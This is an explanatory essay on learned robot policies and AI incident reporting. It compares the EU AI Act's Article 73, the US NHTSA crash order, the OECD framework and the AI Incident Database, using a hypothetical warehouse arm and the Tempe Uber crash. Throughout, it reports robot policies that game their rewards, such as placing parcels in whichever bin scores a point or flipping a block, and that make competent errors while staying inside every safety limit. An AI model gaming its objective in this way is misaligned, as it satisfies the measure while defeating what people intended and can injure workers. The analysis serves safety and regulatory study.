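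A safeguard can also depend on the policy indirectly, through assumptions about what the robot is holding. Suppose the manufacturer limits the contact force to 50 newtons because the arm handles cardboard boxes. Spread over 5 square centimetres of cardboard, that is a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the policy makes the robot pick up a box cutter instead, the same force on an edge 10 mm long and 0.1 mm wide produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. The force limit still works as designed, but the risk assessment was based on the robot picking up the right object.

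Some harms don't involve force. A robot could slowly open a medicine drawer, take out the wrong box and hand it gently to a patient. It would stay inside its movement space and below every speed and force limit, so it wouldn't trigger a protective stop. Similarly, an arm handling the warehouse's reactive chemicals could carefully place an acid in the wrong bin while satisfying all its safety functions. Training on Robometer made competent errors like these more common.

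Engineers can sometimes prevent such a harm with a conventional safeguard. The warehouse could fit each bin with a lid that opens only after a scanner has read the right barcode. The lid would be a safety function whose reliability engineers can calculate, and it would work whether the arm's error came from relying on the camera or from a bad reward. It would also follow the Regulation's order of priorities, because it prevents the dangerous combination instead of warning people about it. Keeping the two chemicals in separate buildings would be better still.

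The lid works because a barcode identifies each parcel and only one bin is correct. A robot that tidies a home or assists a nurse may have to work out from a spoken request which object on a cluttered shelf a person wants, and no simple device can check that judgement. Its manufacturer therefore has to provide evidence about the policy itself, and the evidence needed depends on the likely fault. Three thousand more trials of the original kind would not address either a shortcut or a gamed reward. The manufacturer would need to test the policy in new combinations of conditions for a shortcut, and find a different way of recognising failure for a gamed reward.

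## Does the distinction matter for incident reports?

Suppose the warehouse arm passes its acceptance tests but later puts an acid in the wrong bin, and the fumes injure a worker. The company may have to report the accident within days. By then it knows what the arm did, but probably not whether the cause was a gamed reward, a shortcut or a bad grasp. The first report doesn't need to make that distinction, but it matters later, when investigators explain the accident and researchers count similar ones.

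### Harm triggers a report, whatever the cause

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as any "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The word "incident" matters because a robot arm that games its reward is doing what its training rewarded, so it isn't malfunctioning in the narrow sense.

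When the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, the Article 73 reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Omnibus has since moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

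The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025).

Two other schemes cover all kinds of AI. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items of information that countries inside and outside the OECD could collect. The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors classify harms and near harms, mostly from press articles.

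| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious harm with at least a likely causal link to a high-risk AI system | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 after a disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US standing order | A crash with the automation engaged | 5 days for severe crashes, the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes of automated cars |
| OECD framework | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to harm | Left to each country |
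| AI Incident Database | A public account of harm or near harm | None |

None of these schemes uses the cause of a failure to decide whether it is reportable, so they miss much of the evidence about competent errors. A robot arm trained with a bad reward may put a thousand harmless parcels in the wrong bin before it misplaces one that contains acid, and only that last mistake could require a report under Article 73. The OECD framework would also accept reports of the earlier mistakes, if someone recognised that they were dangerous.

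### Where a report could name the cause

The Commission's draft guidance gives examples of what may count as an incident or malfunction, which the law firm Hunton lists as misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are all symptoms, and different causes can share them. A camera shortcut and a reward for using either bin would both produce "unexpected behaviour".

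Under the US order, companies can state a cause in the written narrative that accompanies each report, but they may ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. They may also request confidentiality for the name of the software version and for whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for). That last item is the closest to covariate shift, although a car can also meet unfamiliar situations within its domain. NHTSA describes the rest of the required information as similar to what the public can get from the police and crash databases, which don't normally include reward functions or training data.

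On the OECD's form, a report about the camera arm would look much like one about the arm that earned a reward for either bin. The person reporting must say how the AI system was related to the incident, and could choose both "direct cause" and "human error", which includes developers' mistakes. An optional box for linking the incident to the training data, with space for a short explanation, would suit the camera arm. The form has no equivalent box for the training objective, so a bad reward could be reported only in free text, perhaps under "AI model". Perset and colleagues acknowledge that some regions or sectors may need further guidelines on reporting causes.

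The AI Incident Database has a field that seems closer to the distinction. It is part of *CSETv0*, an older classification scheme, and annotators could use it to attribute an incident to three kinds of failure. They chose "specification" 45 times, "robustness" 35 times and "assurance" 16 times, and marked the cause as unclear 22 times. These 118 labels cover about 100 incidents, so some incidents received more than one.

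However, "specification" here means that the system's behaviour didn't match the true intentions of its designer, operator or someone similar, which covers every misplaced parcel in the warehouse. "Robustness" means that the system was unsafe because of features or changes in its environment or inputs, which also describes the camera arm. The 45 incidents therefore didn't necessarily all involve bad objectives.

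The newer scheme, the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, separates goals, methods and failures. "Goal" means the job people gave the system, such as autonomous driving, rather than its training objective. Annotators mark a failure cause as "known" if it almost certainly contributed and "potential" if it probably did. The most common known cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. The two schemes define their labels differently and don't necessarily cover the same incidents, so comparing them doesn't show that the main problem in AI systems has shifted from bad specifications to poor generalisation.

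The labels are also partly guesswork. Pittaras and McGregor, who designed the scheme, write in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. In their first trial, experts labelled 41 incidents, found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and marked about half of all the labels as "potential". Once suitable labels existed, labelling an incident took them about three to five minutes, which is enough time to read some news articles but not to test a cause by retraining a policy or swapping two cameras.

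### How the explanation changed after the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car used separate software to decide how to react to the objects it detected, unlike an end-to-end learned policy such as a VLA, which turns images directly into actions. Labels for failures of learned policies therefore fit the case only loosely, but it is still useful because the public explanation of the crash changed so much.

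The day after the crash, Jenkins (2018) reported that the Tempe police chief thought Uber was probably not at fault and that the collision would have been difficult to avoid with either a computer or a person driving. Among the 25 press reports in AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*, some later ones blamed a software problem. Others covered a police report that called the crash "entirely avoidable" and found that the car's safety operator had probably been streaming a television show.

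In November 2019, more than 19 months after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, the US National Transportation Safety Board released more than 400 pages of reports and supporting documents. They showed that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, 2019). Under today's US order, the first report would have been due within five days.

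This evidence probably best fits an insufficient specification in the sense used for road vehicles, where the engineers' description of what the car must handle is incomplete. Specification gaming doesn't fit, because nobody has identified an objective that the car satisfied by failing to stop. If the car had learned to recognise pedestrians from recordings that showed them only at crosswalks, it might have used the crosswalk as a shortcut, but Beene and Levin describe something the engineers left out of the program, not something the car learned from data. Covariate shift isn't a good explanation either, since the car could have had trouble with people crossing away from a crosswalk however often it encountered them.

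The broad labels are too easy to apply. Under CSETv0, someone could choose "specification" because the car didn't do what its designers wanted, "robustness" because it met a pedestrian in an unexpected place, or "assurance" because the person monitoring it was distracted. A separate, machine-generated classification in the database is "lack of capability or robustness". That describes the car reasonably well, but another company couldn't use it to work out what to change.

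### A report in two stages

Regulators could ask for the observed behaviour first and the cause later. Existing rules already partly allow this. Companies that lack information when a US crash report is due must give NHTSA what they have and update it later, and Article 73 of the AI Act lets a provider submit an incomplete report before a complete one. The Act has a more detailed timetable for the most capable general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of these models send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

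The first report on the warehouse incident might record that the arm was instructed to use the right-hand bin, carried the parcel smoothly to the left-hand bin and released it without an alarm. It would also include the injury, the software version and anything unusual about the parcel or the room. This description could fit both the camera arm and the arm rewarded for either bin, so it shouldn't contain the words "shortcut" or "gaming".

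Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the accident's causes. This is especially important for a robot that keeps learning, because further training could replace the policy that caused the accident.

The second report needs records that several organisations may hold:

| Record | What investigators can do with it | Who probably has it |
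|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, instruction and commands from the run | Find the first wrong action | The warehouse |
| The exact policy, with its random seed if it uses one | Repeat the run and try crossed combinations | The robot maker |
| The policy from before reward training | Retrain it on a trusted measure for comparison | The robot maker |
| The reward's code or model, and when training computed it | Score the failed run as training would have scored it | The reward's designer |
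| The demonstrations, with dates and camera positions | Look for misleading pairings and missing situations | Whoever recorded them |
| Changes at the site since the last test | Separate outside changes from the arm's own errors | The warehouse |

An outside researcher usually has none of these, and a warehouse that bought its robot arm may have only the first and last. A regulator that wants to find the cause therefore needs the power to request records from companies other than the one that filed the report.

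Even with every record, investigators may not be able to give one cause for one parcel. In the warehouse example, the arm misplaced 26 parcels in 100 after training on the learned reward and 13 in 100 after training on the completion sensor. At most 13 of those 26 mistakes would have happened with either reward. For a typical misplaced parcel, the chance that the learned reward made the difference is therefore at least

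(0.26 − 0.13) / 0.26 = 50%

Luo's drawer experiment had wrong-drawer rates of about 25% and 16%, so the same calculation gives at least 36%. Data from the accident could change such a figure. For example, if the acid arrived in front of the "wrong" camera, the shortcut would be a more likely explanation.

These shares don't have to add up to 100%, because either removing the camera shortcut or using a better reward could have prevented some of the mistakes. The second report should therefore allow several causes, each with its own evidence and marked "known" or "potential", as in the AI Incident Database.

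The obvious objection is that retraining a robot several times takes far more work than filling in a form, and NHTSA recently streamlined its order to reduce the burden on companies. It seems sensible to require the full second stage only after a serious injury or a repeated failure. For minor incidents, a company could save the records and leave the cause blank.

### What a mixed list does to the counts

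Companies can misreport even the type of system on a car, which is much easier to establish than why a neural network made a mistake. NHTSA found that some had reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and others had done the reverse.

A category that is too broad causes a different problem. In this invented example, a regulator records gamed rewards, shortcuts and compounding errors together as "specification problems":

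| Cause | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed reward | 20 | 40 |
| Shortcut | 50 | 20 |
| Compounding errors | 30 | 30 |
| All "specification problems" | 100 | 90 |

The total falls by 10% while reward gaming doubles. Companies have collected better demonstrations, but their rewards have got worse. A regulator who sees only the total might conclude that companies are writing better rewards.

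DeepMind's public list of specification gaming examples, which combines earlier collections with contributions from other researchers, has a similar limitation, although its purpose is different. Inclusion depends mainly on Krakovna and colleagues' definition of gaming, which is broad enough to cover both the simulated walker that exploited faulty physics and the Lego arm. Applying the definition also requires judging what the designers intended, so one contributor might submit the pushed can from *SimpleVLA-RL* while another might consider it a good solution.

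The list's breadth helps an engineer who wants to know what can go wrong, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how often rewards fail. People contribute cases they notice and find interesting, and the list doesn't record how many systems trained without trouble. If half its robot examples came from simulators, that wouldn't mean half of all reward gaming happens in simulators, since researchers can run far more trials there and publish the strange ones.

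The entries in such lists would be easier to count if each one showed how the score and feedback criteria apply to it. Readers who disagree about what "specification" means could then sort the same entries in their own way.

### Does "gaming" suggest intent?

In ordinary English, someone who games a rule usually knows its purpose and exploits its wording, but Popov's arm didn't need to know the purpose of its reward to learn to flip its block.

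The word "gaming" could also confuse people who fill in fields about intent. In the AI Incident Database's older scheme, an incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved roughly as at least one of the people responsible expected. Annotators marked 72 incidents as accidents and only 4 as deliberate or expected. An incident in which a robot arm games its reward would normally count as an accident, because none of the people responsible expected the behaviour. A reader who sees "gaming" and "accident" in the same report could easily think one of them is a mistake.

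The choice of words can also shift responsibility. "The arm gamed its reward" leaves out the engineers who chose a sensor that counted a parcel in either bin. "The arm learned a shortcut" may direct attention to the people who recorded the demonstrations, even if they put the camera where the robot maker told them to. "The arm met an unfamiliar situation" makes the failure sound like the result of something that happened in the warehouse, perhaps a cleaner moving a camera. A robot maker has a reason to prefer the last description, and its customer has a reason to blame the reward.

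It would help if a report said plainly who did what. For example, it could say that the engineers gave the arm a point for a parcel in either bin, that the arm came to use the nearer bin, and that nobody tested parcels meant for the farther bin. This still wouldn't settle who was at fault, because the reward's designer may have asked for a barcode scanner and been refused, and the warehouse may have ignored weeks of misplaced parcels before the acid arrived.

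One argument for keeping "specification gaming" as a technical label is that it helps engineers find similar failures and the research on them. The label would do less harm in the second report, next to a description of the reward and the people who approved it. Without such a description, a label can leave out the people involved. For example, the machine-generated classification in the AI Incident Database's Tempe entry gives "AI" as the main cause, omitting the engineers who made no provision for jaywalkers and the operator who was supposed to be watching the road.
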